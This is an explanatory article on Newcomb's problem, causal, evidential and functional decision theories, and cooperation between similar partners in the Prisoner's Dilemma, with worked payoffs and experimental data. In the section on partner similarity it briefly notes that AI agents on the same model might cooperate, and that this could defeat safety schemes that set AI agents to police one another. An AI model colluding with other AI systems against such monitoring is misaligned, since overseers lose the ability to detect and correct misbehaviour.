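# Newcomb-like cooperation problems and the decision theories that cooperate in them

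## What are Newcomb-like problems, and why do they matter for cooperation?

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision in which the agent's choice correlates with the outcome in some way other than through the choice's physical effects. In *Newcomblike decision problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky lists several ways this can happen: someone else is predicting the agent, the agent is dealing with someone very similar, or people with different genes behave differently. These problems are prominent in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose, because theories that agree in ordinary cases conflict in these.

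Newcomb-like problems matter for cooperation because partners often resemble or understand one another. Suppose two people would both gain from helping each other, but each would gain a little more by cheating. If they think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Whether they help or cheat can depend on whether they treat that evidence as a reason to act.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb-like problems are named after a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined her and predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would one-box.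 Nobody can change the contents now, and the player knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Going by the predictor's record, people who take one box mostly find the million in it, and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. The argument for taking one box is that it is better to be in the first group. The argument for taking both is that the million is either there or not, and in each column of the table taking both pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one act does better than another whatever the state of the world.

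People disagree about whether to take one box or both, and the disagreement tends to persist. After *Scientific American* ran the puzzle, Nozick counted 89 letters for one box and 37 for both among the first 148 that tried to resolve it, as he reported in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal still finds no consensus after 57 years, and he argues for two boxes in every version of the problem that someone could stage with present technology.

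The two arguments correspond to two general theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here *s* runs over the possible states of the world (full box, empty box), u(a, s) is how good the result is, and P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent does *a*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause:

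U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

The act has no influence over the states in this second sum, so their probabilities are the same whichever act the agent is considering. This is the philosopher David Lewis's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several others, which give the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

Now let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and count value in dollars. For EDT the sums are

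one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

Taking one box comes out ahead when 2,000,000 × *p* is more than 1,001,000, which means *p* must be above 0.5005. The predictor therefore only has to beat a coin toss by slightly more than a twentieth of a percentage point. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, taking one box yields $900,000 on average and taking both yields $101,000.

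Under CDT, let *q* be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more at every value of *q*, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

In Nozick's best case against the evidential sum, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot change who his father was. He also cautions that a clear case does not settle a hard one merely by resembling it, which people quoting the example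 tend to leave out. Whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

The argument for taking one box appeals to results. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. This argument is usually called "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*). Causal decision theorists accept the figures and reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some also concede that, before the prediction, a disposition to take one box causes the million to appear, so a rational person would cultivate that disposition if she could. They still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act when the moment comes. Neal concedes that even CDT can favour one box. He thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the player's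 thoughts, in which case the player cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. The simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, so CDT favours taking one box in that case.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and a partner who thinks alike

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a failure to cooperate. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. They play once, so neither can punish or reward the other later. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the player's payoff and the second is the partner's.

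| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the four payoffs their usual names: temptation (T, here 5) for defecting alone, reward (R, 3) for cooperating together, punishment (P, 1) for defecting together, and sucker (S, 0) for cooperating alone. Defection dominates because it yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Two players who both follow this argument get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

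Suppose the partner is an exact copy of the player, in another room. The copy will do whatever the player does, so either both cooperate and receive 3 each, or both defect and receive 1 each. An EDT agent therefore cooperates. A CDT agent reasons that her move has no effect on the copy's. If *q* is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. Defecting is better by *q* + 1, whatever *q* is, so she defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each receives 1.

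*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) distinguishes two cases, which helps explain the disagreement. A programmer who can alter one of two copies after the copying but before the game should make that copy defect, since the change doesn't affect the other copy. CDT gets this right. But a programmer who is writing the procedure that both copies will run should make them cooperate. The agent in the game has to decide which programmer's position is more like her own.

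### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

Several writers noticed a likeness between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) made the stronger claim that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

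He begins by changing the payoffs. Each prisoner may take or leave a transparent box containing $1,000, and leaving it gives the *other* prisoner $1,000,000. If both take their boxes, each gets $1,000. If both leave them, each gets $1,000,000. If only one prisoner takes a box, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each prisoner ranks these outcomes as in any Prisoner's Dilemma, and the dollar amounts come from Newcomb's problem.

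Three facts describe one prisoner's situation. She can take a thousand dollars. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. She gets the million if and only if her partner does not take his thousand. The first two facts are the same in Newcomb's problem, but there she gets the million if and only if the predictor expects her not to take her thousand. Lewis therefore has to show that a partner's choice can take the place of a prediction, which he does by reducing what the problem requires of a prediction.

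He argues that the prediction need not come before the choice, because that order is only one way to ensure that the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on the result of some process that *could* support one. The best such process is simulation, which means making a replica of the player, putting it in the same predicament, and seeing what it does. Even a poor replica has some predictive power. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, and the player's partner is such a person.

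Lewis writes *r* for the ratio of the small prize to the large one and finds that the two theories conflict once the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. With prizes of a thousand and a million, this threshold is again 0.5005. If the replica is less reliable than that, both theories favour taking the thousand.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist and was not arguing for cooperation. He thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the partners might be. He concluded that anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, and that anyone who defects against a twin should also take both boxes. Some people had dismissed Newcomb's problem as too fantastic to teach anything, and he answered that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Not everyone accepts the equivalence. Neal, for example,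 thinks the dilemma is closer to an impersonal variant of Newcomb's problem. But if the equivalence holds even for some real dilemmas, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is also about whether people who think alike have a reason to cooperate.

### How similar is similar enough?

The standard is very easy to meet with Lewis's payoffs, because a player gains only a thousandth as much from defecting as from the partner's cooperation. It is harder to meet with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let *p* now be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the player, whichever choice that is. A cooperator gets 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff of cooperating is 3p. A defector gets 1 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise, so the expected payoff of defecting is p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when 7p is more than 5, so an EDT agent cooperates when *p*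 exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance *p* of the same choice | Cooperating, 3p | Defecting, 5 − 4p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The same steps with letters in place of numbers give a threshold for any Prisoner's Dilemma:

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With Lewis's amounts, the threshold is 0.5005. Soares and Fallenstein use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which make it 3/4. The partner they describe makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, well above that threshold. The threshold rises as the gap between the temptation and sucker payoffs grows, and falls as the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection grows. CDT has no such threshold, because a CDT agent defects at every *p*, including 1.

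The threshold for cooperating depends on what *p* means, and saying that two people are "80% alike" leaves this open. The calculation assumes that a partner who fails to match does the opposite, so a defector sometimes meets a cooperator and collects 5. If instead the partner copies the player with probability *p* and otherwise defects, defecting always yields 1, cooperating yields an average of 3*p*, and the threshold drops from 5/7 to 1/3.

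For people, *p* is usually a guess. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it may be less of a guess for AI systems, whose code other agents can copy or inspect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) considers agents built on the same language model, or agents who know only that they gave the same answers 95% of the time over a long series of tests. If that figure carried over to the dilemma, cooperating would be worth 2.85 and defecting 1.2, but whether it would is an empirical question. Cooperation between such systems is also not always welcome, because some safety proposals set AI agents to police one another and depend on the agents *not* finding a way to cooperate.

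### Information that can undo the correlation

The evidential case for cooperating depends on what the agent does not know. Neal illustrates this with a story that other writers had used to argue for one-boxing. On a game show, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice is then no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

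An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before taking a piece of information into account. *Updating* means replacing those probabilities with new ones that reflect the information, and choosing by the new ones. Updating can do harm in a Newcomb-like problem, though in most situations it can only help. An example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. If the second player sees cooperation and updates on it, they compare a payoff of 5 for defecting with 3 for cooperating, and defect. A first player who foresees this will defect too, and both end up with 1.

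The second player might have done better by settling on a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every observation an agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible replies, she has four policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first move, or do the reverse. If the first player can tell which policy she has, copying gets her 3 and always defecting gets her 1. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that looks best given her prior and keeps to it whatever she later observes.

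*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about something that calculation alone could settle, such as a distant digit of pi or, for someone who has not yet added them, the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this sum to compare an agent and a predictor's model of that agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work correctly, they must show the same total. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, so it cooperates with a copy of itself.

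On this view, a partner's move can itself be a fact that calculation would reveal, so an agent who can work through a simpler partner's reasoning may learn the move without seeing it. If the agent learns that the partner will cooperate, and updates on it, the choice is again between 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating.

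## How common are Newcomb-like situations in ordinary life?

In 2014, the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that the dispute over Newcomb's problem has practical importance, even though ordinary life contains no exact copies of people and no near-perfect predictors. He thinks that most of the problems people face in dealing with one another are Newcomb-like, and that philosophers use perfect predictors only because they make the structure easy to see.

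### How people give their decisions away

Soares observes that people constantly give off information about how they decide, through channels they barely control, such as facial expressions, posture, speech rhythm and habits. This information is incomplete and sometimes false, since con men can seem honest and shy people can seem shifty, but it correlates with what people go on to do.

People act on what they learn about each other. They form first impressions almost at once, and they seldom hire, live with or start a business with someone before getting to know them. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leaders to approve a project, and he tailored his pitch to what he expected would persuade each one. Each leader therefore faced a situation that Soares had already shaped by predicting how that leader would decide.

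Soares's argument depends mostly on a further condition, that the person would have given off a different signal if she had been going to act differently. Where this holds, others have responded to her decision before she acts on it, much as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent treats the impression she has already made as fixed, so she ignores the connection between her signal and her act.

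He describes two acquaintances who cannot keep a job and blame bad luck. Each time they let someone down, they believe they are taking their best option. Neither can hide their unreliability, so employers and friends make few allowances for them, and both would gain from becoming trustworthy.

Soares claims only that CDT goes wrong in some of these situations. Often the other person's knowledge hardly changes the payoffs, and often nobody notices that there was a decision to make. CDT goes wrong when an agent reasons that the selfish act will leave her better off whatever she has already signalled, and her disposition to reason that way sends the bad signal.

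### The job interview

Soares illustrates the trap with a candidate for a job worth $100,000. She comes across as either confident or shy, and she can act boldly or timidly during the interview.

| | Acts boldly | Acts timidly |
|---|---|---|
| Came across as confident | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Came across as shy | −$10 | $0 |

The −$10 represents being laughed at. Soares stipulates that candidates who are going to be bold come across as confident, and those who are going to be timid come across as shy.

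Suppose the candidate reasons by dominance once she is in the room. She has already made her first impression. If she came across as confident, boldness and timidity pay the same, and if she came across as shy, timidity saves her $10. Timidity never does worse and sometimes does better. In CDT's terms, let *q* be the probability that she came across as confident:

timid: 100,000 × q

bold: 100,000 × q − 10 × (1 − q)

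Timidity is ahead by 10 × (1 − q), so she is timid. But a candidate who reasons this way is going to be timid, so she came across as shy and gets nothing. A candidate who had settled on boldness would have the job, so by following the dominance argument she saves $10 but loses $100,000.

An EDT agent will choose boldness even if the connection between demeanour and act is very weak. If *p* is the probability that the candidate's demeanour matches what she then does, the agent compares an expected payoff of 100,000 × p − 10 × (1 − p) for boldness with 100,000 × (1 − p) for timidity, and chooses boldness if *p* is above 0.500025.

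A CDT agent who thinks about the interview the day before can do better. Her resolve will affect her demeanour, so CDT favours committing to being bold. Soares agrees, but points out that she can keep this commitment only if she doesn't reason causally during the interview, because the argument about the $10 applies just as strongly then.

### Voters and self-driving cars

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* treats voting as Newcomb-like because voters may resemble one another in how they decide whether to vote. (Logical decision theories are the family that includes FDT.) Suppose candidate Kang is losing to candidate Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. A CDT agent holds everyone else's vote fixed, finds that her own would only raise Kang's total to 50,221, and concludes that voting is pointless. Arbital notes an odd consequence of this method. If Kang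 wins by 8,001 to 8,000, each of his 8,001 supporters swung the whole election, but if he wins by 8,003 to 8,000, nobody's vote made any difference.

A voter gets a different answer if she thinks of her decision as settling what everyone who reasons like her will do. If 700 of Kang's supporters are about to stay at home for the reason she is considering, her decision determines 700 votes, and if she decides to vote, Kang wins by 50,920 to 50,833. But she has no good way of knowing whether the number is 700 or 2.

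Turnout is poor evidence that people think this way, because it also has a causal explanation. Neal cites Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) on voters who care about other people. As the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the result falls in proportion, but the total benefit of the better result rises in proportion, so voting can remain worthwhile. Neal also gives a case in which resemblance counts against voting. A conscientious woman supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people support the conservative. She believes that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way, so her decision to vote is evidence of a high conservative turnout. EDT therefore favours staying at home, even if voting is almost no trouble, and Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. At the least, the case shows that a voter needs to know whom she resembles before the resemblance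 gives her any reason to vote.

Machines can face the same kind of problem when people know how they behave. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the trial favours careful driving. The manufacturer then sells thousands of careful cars. Once drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they cut in front of them, as people have reportedly done to timid self-driving cars in real life. The trial measured the effect of a careful act but not the effect of being known to have a careful policy.

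Bell and colleagues believe that such situations are commonplace when AI systems deal with people or with one another. They also show that a standard kind of learning program handles them badly. The program keeps an estimate of the reward that each action brings and comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *x* with which the program takes one box, and the average rewards are:

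one box: 10x

both boxes: 10x + 5

overall: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The overall reward is highest, at 10, when the program always takes one box. But whatever *x* is, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one, so the program drifts towards always taking both and ends up with 5. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a program settles on a policy at all, every action it still takes must be the best one *given* that policy. In some problems that policy is also the best available. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, for example, some of these programs learn to play the three moves equally often, which is optimal.

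They add that most real settings are only partly Newcomb-like, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions and not to its policy. The car example also supports Soares less than it seems to, because other drivers learn the policy from earlier cars, and a manufacturer choosing one policy for the whole fleet can count their reaction as an ordinary effect of the choice. The mistake is made by a program that credits each action only with what follows it.

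### Can strangers tell who will cooperate?

Soares's argument depends on people being able to read one another, at least a little, when the other person has a reason to hide something. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. Everyone knew that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, and they could make unenforceable promises. Each person then played once with each of the other two, for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, and predicted what each would do. Their 198 predictions were right more often than chance.

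Chance accuracy in these experiments is usually above 50%, because most people cooperate and most people expect cooperation. If 70% of players cooperate and guessers with no skill predict cooperation 70% of the time, they will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (*We can see inside*, 2016) therefore measured skill with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. An odds ratio of 1 means no skill. They ran three new experiments and combined them with the 1993 study and with replications by Jeannette Brosig (2002) and by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). They left out players who openly said they would defect, since everyone guessed those correctly.

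The table also includes *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), which reports an experiment with a different design.

| Experiment | People | Predictions | Conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 198 | 30 min, groups of 3 | above chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 min, pairs | odds ratio 2.58 |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt | 158 | 158 | 10 min, pairs | above chance |
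| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 min, groups of 3 or 4 | odds ratio 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 min, groups of 3 | odds ratio 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10–20 min, groups of 2 or 3 | odds ratio 4.00 |
| Manson and colleagues | 105 | 206 | 10 min, groups of 3, game not announced | 109 right, 108.1 expected by chance |

The combined odds ratio for the six experiments with an announced game is 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. People can predict strangers' choices in this setting, but not well, and the results vary a lot between experiments.

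An odds ratio of 2.19 is too small to make cooperation worthwhile at the 1993 payoffs, even for an EDT agent. The largest gap it allows is for partners to expect cooperation from about 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors. If we suppose, generously, that a partner cooperates exactly when she expects cooperation, a cooperator averages $1.19 and a defector $1.81. An EDT agent would cooperate only if the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. In the job interview, though, a 60–40 split is more than enough, because boldness is then worth about $59,700 and timidity about $40,300. So the leak seems to be real, but whether it gives anyone a reason to cooperate depends heavily on the stakes.

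Manson and colleagues told their 105 students about the game only after the conversation, and the students' guesses about how their partners had treated them were no better than chance. Since 136 of the 206 decisions were to cooperate, someone who always guessed "cooperate" would have done much better. In 87% of cases, students guessed that a partner had made the same choice they had just made toward that partner. Once the researchers controlled for the guesser's own decision, students with more psychopathic traits seemed somewhat more trustworthy to their partners.

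One explanation for the difference is that people who know about a game while they talk may have already decided how to play, so a partner can detect their intention. When they don't know about the game, a partner can detect only their general character. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Manson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with an unannounced game in which people who scored high on trust guessed accurately, and another in which partners who met face to face guessed better than partners who chatted online. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed students just before they chose in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Raters around the world saw brief videos or photographs, and later the players' first-round choices, and they also predicted better than chance.

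### Does the leak follow the final choice?

Nozick's case of the inherited disease showed that a correlation between an act and something bad is not always a reason to avoid the act. In a similar case from Arbital, a parasite makes infected people fonder of cats. FDT and CDT agree that someone in this case may as well pet a healthy cat, because whether she is infected does not depend on her decision in any way. Soares's condition about what would have happened otherwise excludes such cases. That makes his argument more plausible, but it also means that evidence of correlation is not enough to support it.

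Second thoughts are a harder problem. Suppose that throughout the 30 minutes of conversation, a player sincerely intends to cooperate. Her partner sees this and decides to cooperate. Alone at her desk, the player thinks of the dominance argument for the first time and defects. Her partner read her intention correctly but couldn't tell from her face that she would later drop it, because she would have looked exactly the same if she had stuck to it.

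Soares's condition would hold in her case only if the partner had detected how she would respond to an argument she had not yet considered. That is possible to some degree, since people prone to clever second thoughts might look slightly less trustworthy from the start. But the contrast between announced and unannounced games suggests, if anything, that people are better at reading intentions than dispositions. Soares's argument is strongest when people settle a decision before others respond to it, and weakest when they have time to reconsider afterwards.

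Some defenders of EDT have a different reason for thinking that these cases are rare. Their argument, the "tickle defence", began with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. A woman who notices her desire (the "tickle") already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking would give her no further evidence, so EDT agrees with CDT that she may as well enjoy it. Similarly, a job candidate whose voice is shaking already knows how she is coming across, so acting timidly gives her no further evidence, and EDT now agrees with CDT that she should save the $10.

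The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, thinks that the tickle defence fails for some Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two partners may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination. A player can notice her inclinations, but she can't know where her deliberation leads until she finishes it. Until then, her choice is still evidence about her partner's. If Ahmed is right, the tickle defence rules out many Newcomb-like cases that rest on blushes and nervous gestures, but not those in which people reason alike.

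### Reputation, honour and repeated dealings

Most people who cooperate will meet again, or will meet each other's friends. A CDT agent who understands this has ordinary causal reasons to be honest, and needs a good model of her social world more than a new decision theory. These reasons may apply even in laboratory games. Sparks and colleagues point out that after talking for several minutes with students from their own university, players may sense that their choice could have consequences later, even if the experimenter has promised anonymity. In other experiments, just seeing pictures of eyes has made people more cooperative.

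Soares grants that reputation and the sense of honour probably developed among people who dealt with each other repeatedly. He also grants that someone could argue CDT handles repeated dealings well enough, although he partly disagrees. He answers that these habits, wherever they came from, also help people in one-off encounters. On his account, people do well in Newcomb-like situations *because* they have tools other than causal reasoning.

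But some of those tools change the problem. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 feels guilt worth *g* points whenever she defects. Defecting now yields 5 − g against a cooperator and 1 − g against a defector. Once *g* is more than 2, cooperating is better in both cases, and a CDT agent cooperates without considering correlation. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argues along these lines in the abstract of a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, holding that cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare, and that people can often deal with them by changing another part of the description instead of settling which rule is right.

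Everyday cooperation cannot show which decision theory people follow, because a person with a conscience and a person who takes account of correlation will often do the same thing. The difference would show up in an agent that others can predict but that has no conscience and no reputation to protect. Soares had such agents in mind when he argued that artificial agents would face Newcomb-like problems without the social tools that help people handle them.

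### Bermúdez's challenge and a predictor that someone could build

In 2018 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life situations that others had proposed as Newcomb problems and rejected all of them. He then challenged his opponents to describe a genuine case fully, and to explain how a rational person in it could believe that her choice is good evidence about the outcome. Soares's examples do not meet this standard. The interview example has exact payoffs, but its perfect link between demeanour and act is stipulated.

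Neal responds to the challenge by describing a predictor that needs no new technology. It sorts people into categories using facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, how tall they are and how large their brains are. It also requires data on how often people in each category take one box. Answers to a hypothetical question would be unreliable, so the organisers lie to a sample of people to convince them that the predictor already works, then watch what they do. They repeat this with different claims about its accuracy until the claimed accuracy matches what the data can support.

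In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. This is far above 50.05%, the accuracy beyond which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

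The hard requirement is that the player have no information that makes the predictor's general accuracy a poor guide to her own case. If she knows her category and what the predictor does with it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, as with the philosophy student on the game show. If the categories depend on things she doesn't know about herself, such as brain volume, the problem can work as intended. Neal considers private knowledge the greatest threat, because a player who has just thought of an unusual argument may suspect that she is no longer typical of her category.

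Psychologists have come close to staging such a problem. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a computer program had studied their earlier choices and predicted their next one, and 65% of them took one box. The program did not exist, but the researchers later found from the data that a simple rule would have predicted correctly about 70% of the time. Neal thinks this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same data.

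Neal shows that a Newcomb problem is possible without magic, which is a good answer to Bermúdez, but he does little to show that such problems are common. He expects that nobody will ever run the full version, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. It also requires people to know less about how others judge them than they usually do.

### Why Neal defects against a partner but gives way to a simulator

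Neal suspects that a prediction about the individual player confuses people's intuitions, so he first considers a simpler, *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which one prediction covers everyone. The organisers put the million in every opaque box if most people in the population take one box, and in none if most take two. Players know that the majority is, say, 80%, but not whether it takes one box or two.

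A player who considers herself typical begins with even odds. If one-boxers are the majority, she has an 80% chance of being one of them, and if they are the minority, a 20% chance. After taking one box, her probability that the million is there is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both boxes at $201,000. But in any given population, everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, even though each two-boxer expected to be poor. This means the objection "Why aren't you rich?" doesn't apply to two-boxers here.

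Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is of this kind. His version uses the payoffs that Lewis used to link it to Newcomb's problem. Two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, must each decide whether to divert $1,000 to herself, which would lose the other $1 million. Sue is a fairly good model of Alice, but an equally good model of any other embezzler. So if Alice cooperates, she learns only that cooperation is probably a little more common among people like her.

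Even this slight evidence is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. Suppose all Alice knows about such people is that she has watched 2*a* of them and half cooperated. Cooperating raises her probability that Sue cooperates by 1/(4*a* + 2), and defecting lowers it by the same amount. EDT favours cooperation if this shift exceeds 0.0005, which it does unless she has watched about a thousand people or more. By this measure almost any one-off dilemma between similar strangers is Newcomb-like, so Neal is closer to Soares than to Briggs on how often EDT and CDT disagree.

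Neal disagrees with Soares about what to do. If the embezzlers form pairs at random, those who cooperate average $1,000 less than those who defect. Cooperators can average more than defectors if pairs form within groups that differ in how cooperative they are, but Neal would still defect, because Alice's choice cannot change which group she belongs to. He attributes any remaining discomfort with defecting to morality, since the standard problem assumes that the two players care nothing for each other. An EDT agent would answer that her choice is still her best evidence about which group she is in. This is the same dispute as the original one over Newcomb's problem, and examples from daily life don't settle it.

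Neal takes one box when the predictor simulates him because he might himself be the simulation, and his choice would then decide what goes into the box. A player in this position gives a probability of one half to being the person and one half to being the simulation. If she is the person, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the real player's box. CDT therefore values taking one box, compared with taking both, at

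½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500

The calculation assumes that a simulated player would care what happens to the real one. Neal thinks she would, because for all she knows she is the real player. Alice, by contrast, knows that she is Alice and that Sue is someone else, so nothing she decides can cause what Sue does.

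## Which decision theories cooperate with a similar or well-informed partner?

Most writers who think Alice should cooperate accept that she has no effect on Sue. Some argue that Sue reasons as Alice does, so the same reasoning determines both choices. Others argue that Sue may know how Alice decides and respond to it, which she could do even if the two were nothing alike.

### Superrationality

The argument from shared reasoning is older than the theories that formalise it. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two players should be able to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if each knows that the other is rational. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later explanation by J. V. Howard, who compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to a sum without copying. If equally rational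 players in the same position also reach the same answer, they get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, and they should prefer 3.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" in magazine columns from 1983, later reprinted in a book (Hofstadter, 1985). He thought that rational players in such a game would reason their way to the same answer, much as they would in arithmetic, so if reasoning leads one of them to cooperate, it will lead the others to cooperate too. He did not think that one player's choice causes another's.

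The weak point of this argument is how alike the players have to be. Hofstadter thought they only had to know that they were similarly able thinkers, but many decision theorists disagree. The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently, and should exploit their mistakes. A player who doesn't is like a bridge expert who usually loses but says she would have won if the others had played correctly.

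### Four theories against an exact copy

When an agent plays against an exact copy of herself, the similarity between the players is not in doubt. To compare cooperating with defecting, she has to imagine doing each, including the one she won't do. Decision theories differ on what else she should imagine changing when her action changes.

A CDT agent can picture the world as a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. She sets her own act, follows the arrows forward, and leaves everything else unchanged. No arrow runs from her act to the copy's, so she holds the probability of the copy's move fixed at some *q* and defects.

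An EDT agent compares the situations in which she cooperates with those in which she defects, without holding anything fixed across them. In all of these situations, the copy makes the same move as she does.

This method makes her choice depend on why she thinks she might cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100 who is nearly certain that she will take the $1 unless a cosmic ray disturbs her brain, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. For her, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so EDT favours the $1. The same kind of belief can prevent cooperation between copies. If an agent thinks that only a cosmic ray could make her cooperate, her cooperating is no evidence about what her copy will do, because the ray missed the copy.

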